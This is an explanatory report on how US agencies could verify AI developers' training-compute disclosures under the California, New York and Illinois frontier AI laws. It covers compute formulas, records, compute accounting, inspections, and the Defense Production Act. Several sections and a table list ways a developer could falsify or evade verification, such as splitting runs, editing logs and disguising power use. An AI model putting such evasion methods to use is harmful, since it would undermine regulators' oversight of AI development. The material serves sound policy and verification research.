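# Subpoena, inspection and audit powers for checking AI compute disclosures in the United States

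## What is an AI compute disclosure, and why would an agency need power to check it?

An AI compute disclosure is a statement that an AI developer or data center operator makes to government about the computing power it has or has used. It can be a figure or just a statement that a model is above or below a legal threshold. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that impose duties only on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Whether a company has those duties depends on how much computing it used for training, and most of the evidence is in its own records or those of its suppliers. An agency that doubts the company's account could compel evidence in three ways: a subpoena for records, an inspection of the building where the chips run, or an audit by an outside firm that the law requires the company to hire. The Fourth Amendment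 to the US Constitution limits how government may use these powers.

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that its output fits the training data better, and each adjustment requires additions and multiplications. The threshold, 10^26, is a one followed by 26 zeros. Suppose a training run uses 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it achieves 40% of that maximum speed, a share engineers call utilization. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 after ten million seconds, a little under four months.

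### Why the laws count operations

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a threshold that companies can apply to themselves. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, because training a model with more of it generally produces a better model. Developers can also forecast how much they will use, because reserving thousands of chips for months takes planning. The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told developers to report large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and states then adopted the threshold.

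California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definition of a covered model each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how simple the test is and whether a developer can tell before training begins whether the law will apply. It must also aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

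The proxy has become looser since then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. This matters for verification as well as for policy. If every leading model had used ten times the threshold, an investigator could be wrong by a factor of three and still reach the right answer, but when important models are close to the threshold, an error of a factor of two can change the answer to whether the law applies.

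### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in stages.

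All three statutes use the same threshold. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the two kinds of arithmetic that chips perform. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, so the duties can apply before the training run passes the threshold. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

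Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally.

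| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for framework and audit |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
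| Compute figure required by the statute | No | No, though the office can add items to its form | No, though the agency can add items to its form |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other firms' models fall outside the definition. On the same reading, a data-center operator that rents chips to a developer has no obligations to the states under these acts, even though its billing records may be among the best evidence of what the developer did.

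### Compute decides who is covered, and nobody has to state it

The last row of the table matters most for verification. In California, the transparency report must give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither list includes training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these requirements almost word for word. Both states also require registration forms, which the statutes call disclosure statements. These cover the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people.

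So an agency usually has no figure to check. By registering in New York, a company in effect concedes that it trained a model above the threshold. If a company thinks it is below the threshold, or wants others to think so, it files nothing, and the agency has to notice the missing filing and then work out the figure itself.

New York and Illinois could partly fix this without new legislation. In both states the disclosure statement must contain all the information that the agency requires, and New York's office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. Either agency could presumably require developers to report the compute used for each model. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so a company that qualifies as one but denies it would not report its compute. California has no registration form, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's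 statute gives the supervising agency no comparably broad power to make rules.

The statutes' bans on false statements do not fill the gap. They cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false statement that training a model took 8 × 10^25 operations is, on its face, about neither. The bans also bind only frontier developers, so an attorney general would have to prove the company was over the threshold before relying on them. New York and Illinois separately penalize false information in a disclosure statement, which would include a false compute figure if the form required one.

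The threshold question also comes up again with every release, even for a company that is plainly a frontier developer, because the transparency report is due only for a new *frontier* model. A developer that crossed 10^26 last year owes no report for a new model trained with less. Kaplan was speaking to the public, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid a filing, but the same sentence in a letter to a regulator would be a compute disclosure with legal consequences for each model it covered.

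### Why a count might come out too low

For now, each company classifies itself. Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to work out whether their training exceeds, or is meant to exceed, the threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar advice to companies approaching it.

A company has some reasons to stay just below the compute threshold. It avoids having to publish documents that rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers will read, and having to report incidents within 72 hours. If its revenue is above $500 million, it also avoids paying a share of the supervising agency's costs in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, undergoing a yearly outside audit in Illinois. It is hard to say how strong these reasons are, because the three laws impose fairly light duties and the best-known developers already publish much of what they require.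 The reasons would be stronger if legislators attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

Honest error is at least as likely as deliberate misreporting. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning over the following months. The statutory total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but an engineer asked for "the training compute" might give only the first figure. The total can also cross the threshold long after release, if a team trains an existing model further and nobody updates the total. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may also have to count the operations used to build it, because the definition includes the original run together with later changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The statutes do not settle whether the company must count those operations,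 and it may have no way of knowing the original developer's figure.

Outsiders can also overestimate how much compute a model used. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov compared Kaplan's statement with an earlier guess that Anthropic had first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now thinks the company probably used half as many chips as that guess assumed, at lower utilization and with a different number format. The format matters because many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so anyone who infers operations from chip time has to know which format the run used. This is one commenter's reconstruction, and the revised figure is also a guess, but it shows how a well-informed outsider using only public information can put a model on the wrong side of 10^26. An agency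 relying on the same information would do no better, and it could hardly take a company to court on that evidence.

### Reporting duties and investigative powers

A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information, while an investigative power lets the government find it out for itself. Laws often include both, but a legislature has to create each one. Tax law, for example, requires people to file returns and lets the tax agency summon their bank records. The three AI statutes consist almost entirely of reporting duties. None has a subpoena or inspection clause, so an agency that wants to investigate must look to its general powers under other laws. New York and Illinois require a registered developer to name a contact person for official inquiries, but state no consequence if the answers lack detail. A developer must keep for five years the unredacted versions of what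 it publishes, but no provision requires it to keep training logs or chip invoices.

Two proposed schemes for checking compute disclosures depend on the developer's consent, which a developer with something to hide can withhold. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute among activities, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems so they can check such figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job run on their chips and publish totals from the log. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, when companies would be under strong pressure to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could cut the error to about 6%.

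An *administrative subpoena* is an agency's written demand for records or testimony, issued without a judge. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the recipient can object there. In a compute investigation, the agency would ask for records such as training logs, chip purchase records and cloud bills, and it could send a similar demand to a supplier. A subpoena is inexpensive and can cover a training run that ended a year ago, but the agency relies on the recipient to search its own records, and the recipient can hand over only what it has kept.

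In an *inspection*, officials enter the premises. At a data center, they could count the chips, identify their models and compare both with what the operator declared. If the owner refuses entry, inspectors ordinarily need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant on a lesser showing than a criminal search warrant requires. The Supreme Court has made an exception for some closely regulated industries, where warrantless inspections can be lawful under certain conditions. An inspection provides good evidence of what hardware is in the building that day, but much weaker evidence of how it was used months earlier.

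In a *compelled audit*, the law requires the developer to commission an examination by an outside firm and give that firm access. Auditors can spend weeks inside a company and bring technical skills that a small state office lacks. But the developer usually chooses and pays them, and they examine only what the statute requires. Illinois will require the first audits of this kind for frontier AI in 2028, to check compliance with its statute's framework and transparency rules.

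The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It binds state agencies as well as federal ones, through the Fourteenth Amendment. It also protects companies. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has a right against unreasonable searches of its papers, and in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) it extended the warrant requirement to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public. A developer's training logs and the locked halls of a data center therefore both have some protection. How much they have depends on what courts consider unreasonable, and courts are more lenient toward demands for documents than toward physical entry by officials. The Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so whether it limits a private auditor may depend on how closely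 the state directs the auditor's work.

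## What evidence would show whether a compute report is true?

An investigator can calculate the compute used in a training run in two ways. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it processed. The second uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used. If a developer's report is accurate, both results should be close to the reported figure. The arithmetic is simple, and almost all the difficulty is in getting reliable inputs.

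### Two ways to calculate training compute

The model-based formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that software cuts the training text into. For each token, the chips multiply by every parameter and add up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. They then work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *scaling laws as governance clocks*. At about six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the legal threshold.

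Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters. An investigator who multiplied by the total number of parameters would get a figure several times too high.

The hardware-based formula is:

compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and the number of chips and the running time come from bills or logs. Utilization is much harder to determine. It depends on the training software, the network between the chips and how often parts break, and normally only the people who ran the job know it. Outside estimators often assume about 40%.

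### A worked case

Suppose a developer reports that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold. The developer's cloud invoices show that it rented 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days. Each H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 35 days is about 3.02 million seconds, so at full speed the chips could have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations. No real run reaches full speed, so the table shows the total operations at several levels of utilization, and how many training tokens each total implies if the model has 400 billion active parameters.

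| Average utilization over the 35 days | Operations | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6.0 × 10^25 | 25 trillion |
| 27% | 8.0 × 10^25 | 33 trillion |
| 33% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 42 trillion |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 50 trillion |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 62 trillion |

If the chips averaged 40% utilization, the run used about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model counts as a frontier model. The developer's figure is right only if they averaged about 27%. The investigator doesn't need the exact utilization, though, because the legal question depends only on whether it was above or below a third.

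An average of 27% is quite possible, because large runs lose time to broken chips and slow networks. The developer might also say that the chips did reach 40%, but that training took only 23 days and the team used the rest of the rental for tests and serving customers. The invoices are consistent with both explanations and with a false report, because cloud providers typically charge for reserved chips whether or not the customer uses them.

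Job logs can settle whether a compute report is true. The software that assigns work to chips logs when the training job started and stopped and which chips it used. The training program usually keeps its own log of how many tokens the model has processed. The report is accurate if that log ends at 33 trillion tokens and false if it ends at 50 trillion. The training code also shows which number format the run used, which matters because an 8-bit run at 40% utilization would have performed about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, twice the 16-bit total for the same chips and time.

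### How far outside estimates can go

People outside the company have to guess most of these inputs. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that public estimates by the research group Epoch AI can be off by as much as a factor of 30. If an estimate is 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Ritchie adds that researchers cannot produce any estimate for half of the models they track, including almost every leading model of the past year.

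Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements can be true, since Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models and the largest may have used more.

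Errors in the inputs also multiply. In the backslashN thread, Nesov's original guess for Opus 4 assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. The revised guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. Model size counts twice in this calculation because a larger model also gets proportionally more text. Cutting the size by 30% and halving the tokens per parameter therefore reduces the total by a factor of about four.

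Outsiders would find it hard to infer compute from a model's capabilities, because later stages of training can raise them a lot without changing the main run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

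Company spending is even less precise evidence, because a single run near the threshold would be too small to notice in the total. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, the 84 million chip-hours rented in the worked case would cost $168 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

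### Which records exist and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | What it can prove | How someone could falsify or evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduler logs | Developer, or the cloud provider if it runs the scheduler | Which job ran on which chips, and when | Mislabel a job, split it into many small ones, delete entries |
| Chip telemetry | Developer or data-center operator | How busy the chips were from minute to minute | Switch off collection, keep only averages, edit the data |
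| Cloud invoices | Cloud provider and developer | The most chip-hours the developer can have used at that provider | Rent through an affiliate or from several providers |
| Power bills | Utility and data-center operator | Roughly how much hardware was running in the building | Generate power on site, attribute the use to other tenants |
| Purchase records | Chip maker, reseller and buyer | How many chips a company owns, of which type and since when | Buy through an intermediary |
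| Saved checkpoints | Developer, often on rented storage | The model's size, and its state at points during training | Delete some of them, or pass off a trained model as the start of the run |

Dean and Larsen propose that scheduler logs record the owner, chip type, time window, chip-hours, code and datasets for each research or training job, along with pointers to any other jobs it started. The pointers matter because a developer can split a training run into dozens of jobs that each look like a small experiment, and because AI agents now start jobs themselves. However, the laws measure compute in operations, so an agency would still need token counts or telemetry to convert the logged chip-hours into operations.

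Telemetry is the data that chips and servers produce about their own operation, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The figure that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool labels "GPU utilization" is the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 100% on this measure while doing a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. An investigator who put that 100% into the hardware formula would get a total three times too high. A developer could exploit the same confusion to understate its compute by quoting whichever reading is lowest.

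Power bills can help check the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the 35-day run in the worked case would have used about 109,000 megawatt-hours. If the bill shows a third of that, most of the chips were off or somewhere else. But an inspector can't reliably tell 27% utilization from 40% using the bill, because chips use power to move data as well as to do arithmetic, and the building's other equipment is on the same meter.

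A developer's purchase records don't show the chips it rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing power developers use from what they own, because some rely mainly on chips rented from other companies. For those developers, cloud invoices are more useful evidence than purchase records, but the cloud provider may have little other evidence if the developer encrypts its data.

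Checkpoints are copies of the model that the training program saves every so often, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. An investigator can work out the number of parameters almost directly from the file size of the final checkpoint. To find out how much text the model has processed, the investigator also needs the step counter that many programs save with the weights, or a series of earlier checkpoints. Developers of frontier models have an ordinary reason to delete most of the earlier checkpoints, because such large files are expensive to store.

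The developer controls the most informative records, and the records it cannot alter by itself are less informative, so it is important to use both together. Suppose the developer in the worked case trained on 50 trillion tokens but edited the training log to end at 33 trillion. At 40% utilization, the smaller run would take 23 days, leaving about 28 million chip-hours on the company's invoices with no job to explain them. The company would have to invent other jobs, give them plausible owners and code, and make the telemetry match. Each step is possible but involves more employees and creates more chances of a mismatch.

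### Which operations count

A developer and an agency could disagree about the total compute even with perfect logs, because training involves several kinds of work that one side might leave out.

One dispute is whether to count recomputation. During training, chips store intermediate results for the backward pass through the model. To save memory, the software often discards some of these results and calculates them again. If the chips repeat the whole forward calculation, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Engineers use two measures of utilization. "Model FLOP utilization" counts only the operations that the model-based formula requires, while "hardware FLOP utilization" counts every operation the chips performed.

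Counting recomputation could decide whether the law applies in the worked case. If the model-based formula gives 8 × 10^25 operations but the developer's chips recomputed everything, they performed about 1.07 × 10^26. The statutes don't mention recomputation, but a literal count of operations includes repeated work. The developer could answer that the formula is the usual way to state a model's training compute, and that a legal duty shouldn't depend on how a team manages memory. Both readings are reasonable, and the agency could avoid the dispute by specifying one in its reporting form.

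The statutes name reinforcement learning but don't say how much of it to count. In this stage, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model produces 12 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 5 trillion of them. The learning adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to the original 8 × 10^25, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25. Including the operations used to produce the attempts raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26.

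Anthropic's own figure is similarly ambiguous. According to backslashN, a follow-up post on Twitter said the number includes reinforcement learning, but it is unclear from that summary whether this covers the compute used to generate attempts. That may be hard to determine from company logs. Dean and Larsen's scheme puts the attempts under "internal inference", the same heading as staff use of coding assistants, so an agency that added up only the jobs labeled as training would miss them.

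Synthetic data raises the same question. Developers often train a new model on text that an existing model wrote or rewrote. The statutory definition covers only the new model's training run and later modifications, so the better reading is probably that it excludes the operations used to produce that text. A developer could then reduce the compute it has to count by shifting work from training to data preparation. Dean and Larsen would flag any use of a model whose output later feeds into training, including conversations with customers, which would at least let an auditor see how much computing this involves.

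Splitting a training run doesn't reduce its total compute, but it makes the total harder to see. At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 35 days, so 17 sites of that size could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time. No single operator's records would look unusual. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become easier as distributed training, which links chips in different places, improves. Developers can also split a run over time. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training the same underlying model and release versions of it along the way. If so, the count for each new version has to include the compute used to train the earlier ones.

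### Compute accounting

It is harder to show that a company has no undeclared run than to examine a particular run. Compute accounting does this indirectly, by showing that the company's other work left too little chip time for an undeclared run. Suppose a company has 200,000 H100s and says that it has never trained a model above the threshold. For one 90-day quarter, the accounting would go as follows.

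1. Establish what the chips could have done. 200,000 chips for 90 days is 432 million chip-hours.
2. Calculate what an undeclared run would need. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, or 56 million at an efficient 50%.
3. Add up the uses that the company declares. Suppose these are 230 million chip-hours for serving customers, 60 million for declared training, 70 million for experiments and 30 million during which chips were idle.
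4. Check samples of each category against telemetry, customer bills or re-runs of the work.
5. Subtract the verified uses. The four categories sum to 390 million, which leaves 42 million chip-hours unexplained, too few for a separate run of 10^26.

The conclusion holds only if the verification in step 4 does. Idle time is hard to verify because an idle chip leaves no work to inspect. If the agency can't confirm the 30 million idle hours, the unexplained total rises to 72 million, which is enough for an undeclared run. A company could also falsely declare that a job involved a lot of recomputation, or repeated work, and use the spare capacity for something else. Scher and Thiergart list this as a difficulty for the method, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the problem of duplicated operations in technical detail.

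The agency also has to carry the accounting over from one quarter to the next, because a gap of 42 million chip-hours is too small for an undeclared run above the threshold, but two such gaps in a row are enough. The method is much weaker against a company that adds to a run it has already declared. The 60 million chip-hours of declared training come to about 8.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization. Another 11 million chip-hours would take that model over the threshold, and they would fit easily within the gap. To rule this out, the agency needs the declared model's training log and checkpoints.

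Compute accounting works best for companies close to the threshold, because the same percentage error leaves more chip-hours unexplained at a larger company. Even at the 6% error that Dean and Larsen think achievable, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could leave about 130 million chip-hours a quarter unexplained, nearly enough for two runs at the threshold. For the company with 200,000 chips, the figure is 26 million, too few for one run. The largest developers will mostly have crossed the threshold already, and the open question for them is usually about a particular model.

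A company can sometimes avoid accounting for every job by showing that certain chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Training across thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. An inspector could then confirm the wiring and rule out those chips without reading any code. The restriction would be expensive for a company that wants to move its chips freely between training and customer service, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

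### What a site visit can add

Documents describe hardware that the agency hasn't seen. Officials can check the documents in four ways by visiting the site, though when they may enter without the owner's consent is a separate question.

The simplest check is to count the chips. Inspectors can pick racks at random, read the chips' identifiers and compare them with the inventory and purchase records. They should check the model of chip as well as the number, since replacing H100s with a faster type raises the actual computing power without changing the count. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers offer little protection against deliberate deception. Some chips carry a cryptographic key that could identify them more reliably, but it is unclear how well those keys would resist an attacker with physical access to the chip.

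Inspectors can also compare power meter readings with the scheduler logs. If a log shows that a job on 100,000 chips ended on day 23, the power draw should change then. If it doesn't, something else was running. Total power use is harder to interpret in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI servers and ordinary ones. A company could also disguise its power use, for example by running a training job 20% slower so that it looks like a model serving customers.

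Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make such disguises harder. An inspector gets temporary access to the code and confirms that a particular job is, for example, customer service, while instruments record its power draw and network traffic as a baseline. On later visits the inspector uses only the instruments, and asks to see the code again if the readings have changed.

Re-running a sample of the training is the strongest check on a declared run. The developer gives the inspector two consecutive checkpoints, along with the data, settings and random seed used between them. The inspector repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint and sees whether the result matches the later one. In the worked case, repeating one-thousandth of the declared run would take 1,000 H100s a little over two days. The match may not be exact, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which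 slightly changes the rounding errors. The inspector therefore has to decide in advance how much deviation to accept.

A successful re-run shows that the sampled stretch of training happened as described and how much compute it took. If enough random samples match and the checkpoints form an unbroken series, the agency can scale up from the samples to estimate the total. The inspector should also check that the first checkpoint contains only the random numbers with which training starts, because a developer could hide the first half of a run by presenting a half-trained model as the starting point. Re-running also involves the developer's weights and code, which are its most sensitive property. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running on computers that both sides trust, as do Baker and colleagues. A US agency could perhaps take the simpler approach of watching the re-run on the developer's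 own machines, but it would then have to confirm that those machines were running the code they appeared to run.

Finally, inspectors can look for undeclared clusters. In a declared building, they can walk through halls missing from the inventory and follow network cables that leave the site. But such a visit can't reveal chips kept elsewhere. At 40% utilization, about 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year and would draw a little over 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more capacity than that, and note that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They think tracking chips from the factory onward is more reliable, because only a few companies make them. To do this, a US agency would start from the chip maker's sales records and ask where each large order went.

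### How feasible these methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many such methods in November 2024 and estimated how long each would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of who owns which chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of how chips are used, with full training records | High | Under 1 year |
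| Comparing power and network readings with a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The methods at the top of the table establish what hardware exists and what the company says it did with that hardware. Ratings are lower for methods that have to prove the company's account is true.

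Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, reach a similar judgment from a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work without the others. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work. The researchers expect that a determined cheater could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, but that the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

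Nobody can yet reliably predict, from a description of a training job and a cluster, the best utilization the job could have reached or how much power it should have drawn. This open problem on their list is central to the worked case, because an expert who could make those predictions could tell an agency whether 27% was a plausible figure before it had seen any logs. Another open problem is how to detect code and data designed to fool a re-run.

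Both papers evaluate methods by whether one government could use them to catch another that is willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. That standard is much higher than a state agency needs, and Scher and Thiergart leave less capable adversaries and domestic regulation to future work. A US company hiding a training run would have to keep its engineers quiet, and its cloud provider, chip supplier and utility would still have their own records. Methods that a foreign intelligence service could defeat may therefore be good enough here. Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often replace technology. An inspector who can read the training code and logs on the developer's premises doesn't need secure monitoring devices or power signatures, but the developer has to expose the trade secrets those tools would protect.

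## Which investigative powers do agencies already have?

Several agencies can already demand records that would help check compute disclosures, but legislatures wrote their powers for other purposes. The broadest power belongs to the President under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry to support national defense. The act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the act to collect regular reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order the rule was based on. State attorneys general can subpoena records when they investigate violations of certain laws. The frontier AI laws do not give them new investigative powers or a right to enter data centers.

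| Power | Who holds it | Papers | Premises | Fit with compute disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | President, delegated to Commerce | Yes, from anyone | Yes | Good, if the purpose is national defense |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce | Yes, from anyone subject to the act | Controlled items, such as advanced chips | Good for counting chips, poor for training runs |
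| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, who can delegate it | Yes | No | Only where a foreign party is involved |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No | Good for a one-time study |
| California Government Code | Attorney general | Yes | No | Good, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 |
| New York Executive Law | Attorney general | Yes | No | Good for repeated or persistent violations |
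| New York Financial Services Law | Department of Financial Services | Yes | No, for companies it does not license | Unclear |
| Illinois Consumer Fraud Act | Attorney general | Yes | No | Weak, unless the false figure misled consumers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | Yes, from model providers | No, but it can demand access to the model | Good, because providers must document compute |

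### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require reports, order companies to keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The power applies to any person, including a developer's cloud provider, chip supplier and electric utility.

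The developer in the worked case says that its 100,000 rented chips averaged only 27% utilization. To check this, Commerce could use section 705 to order the developer to report how many tokens it trained on, subpoena the scheduler logs, question the engineers under oath and compare their answers with the cloud provider's bills. It could also order developers to keep their training logs, which none of the three state laws requires.

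The act requires officials to first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. A company can keep its original records on its own premises if it supplies copies and certifies under oath that they are accurate. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. On its face, this restriction would stop Commerce from passing a compute figure to California or New York to help them enforce their own laws.

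The act's clause on enforcing subpoenas in court mentions only testimony and documents. To enforce an inspection, the government would probably have to use the next section, which lets a court order compliance with any provision of the act. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000 or sent to prison for up to a year. The training run in the worked case would cost $168 million, so the prison term is a more serious threat than the fine.

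The main legal doubt is which purposes section 705 allows. It covers information needed to enforce or administer the act, and Congress added a sentence in 2003 to confirm that this includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Finding out which companies can train very large models fits that description fairly well, but checking whether a company owes California a transparency report does not.

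### What Commerce proposed in September 2024

Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect reports from companies on their development of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would also report its location and total computing power.

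Commerce began on January 26, 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system and explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024). Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces export controls, would run the system. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) describes the reporting duty as applying to computing providers as well as AI developers. The later state laws don't cover computing providers.

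The threshold for models was 10^26 operations. For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second, with fast network links between the machines. The 100,000 H100s in the worked case would fall just below the cluster threshold, because their combined maximum is 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, they could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. On 8-bit numbers, their combined maximum would be about twice the threshold.

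Each quarter, a company above either threshold would tell the bureau what it had done in that quarter and what it planned to do in the following six months. The bureau would then send written questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For models, the required topics were:

- training activities and how the company protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
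- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

Compute was not a separate topic, but a company that reported a model would in effect have admitted that training it took more than 10^26 operations. The bureau could also have asked for the exact figure in its questions about training.

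Under the proposal, a company that had filed once and then fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. This would have given the bureau almost two years of signed statements to compare with other evidence. But the proposal had the same weakness as the state laws when a company never filed.

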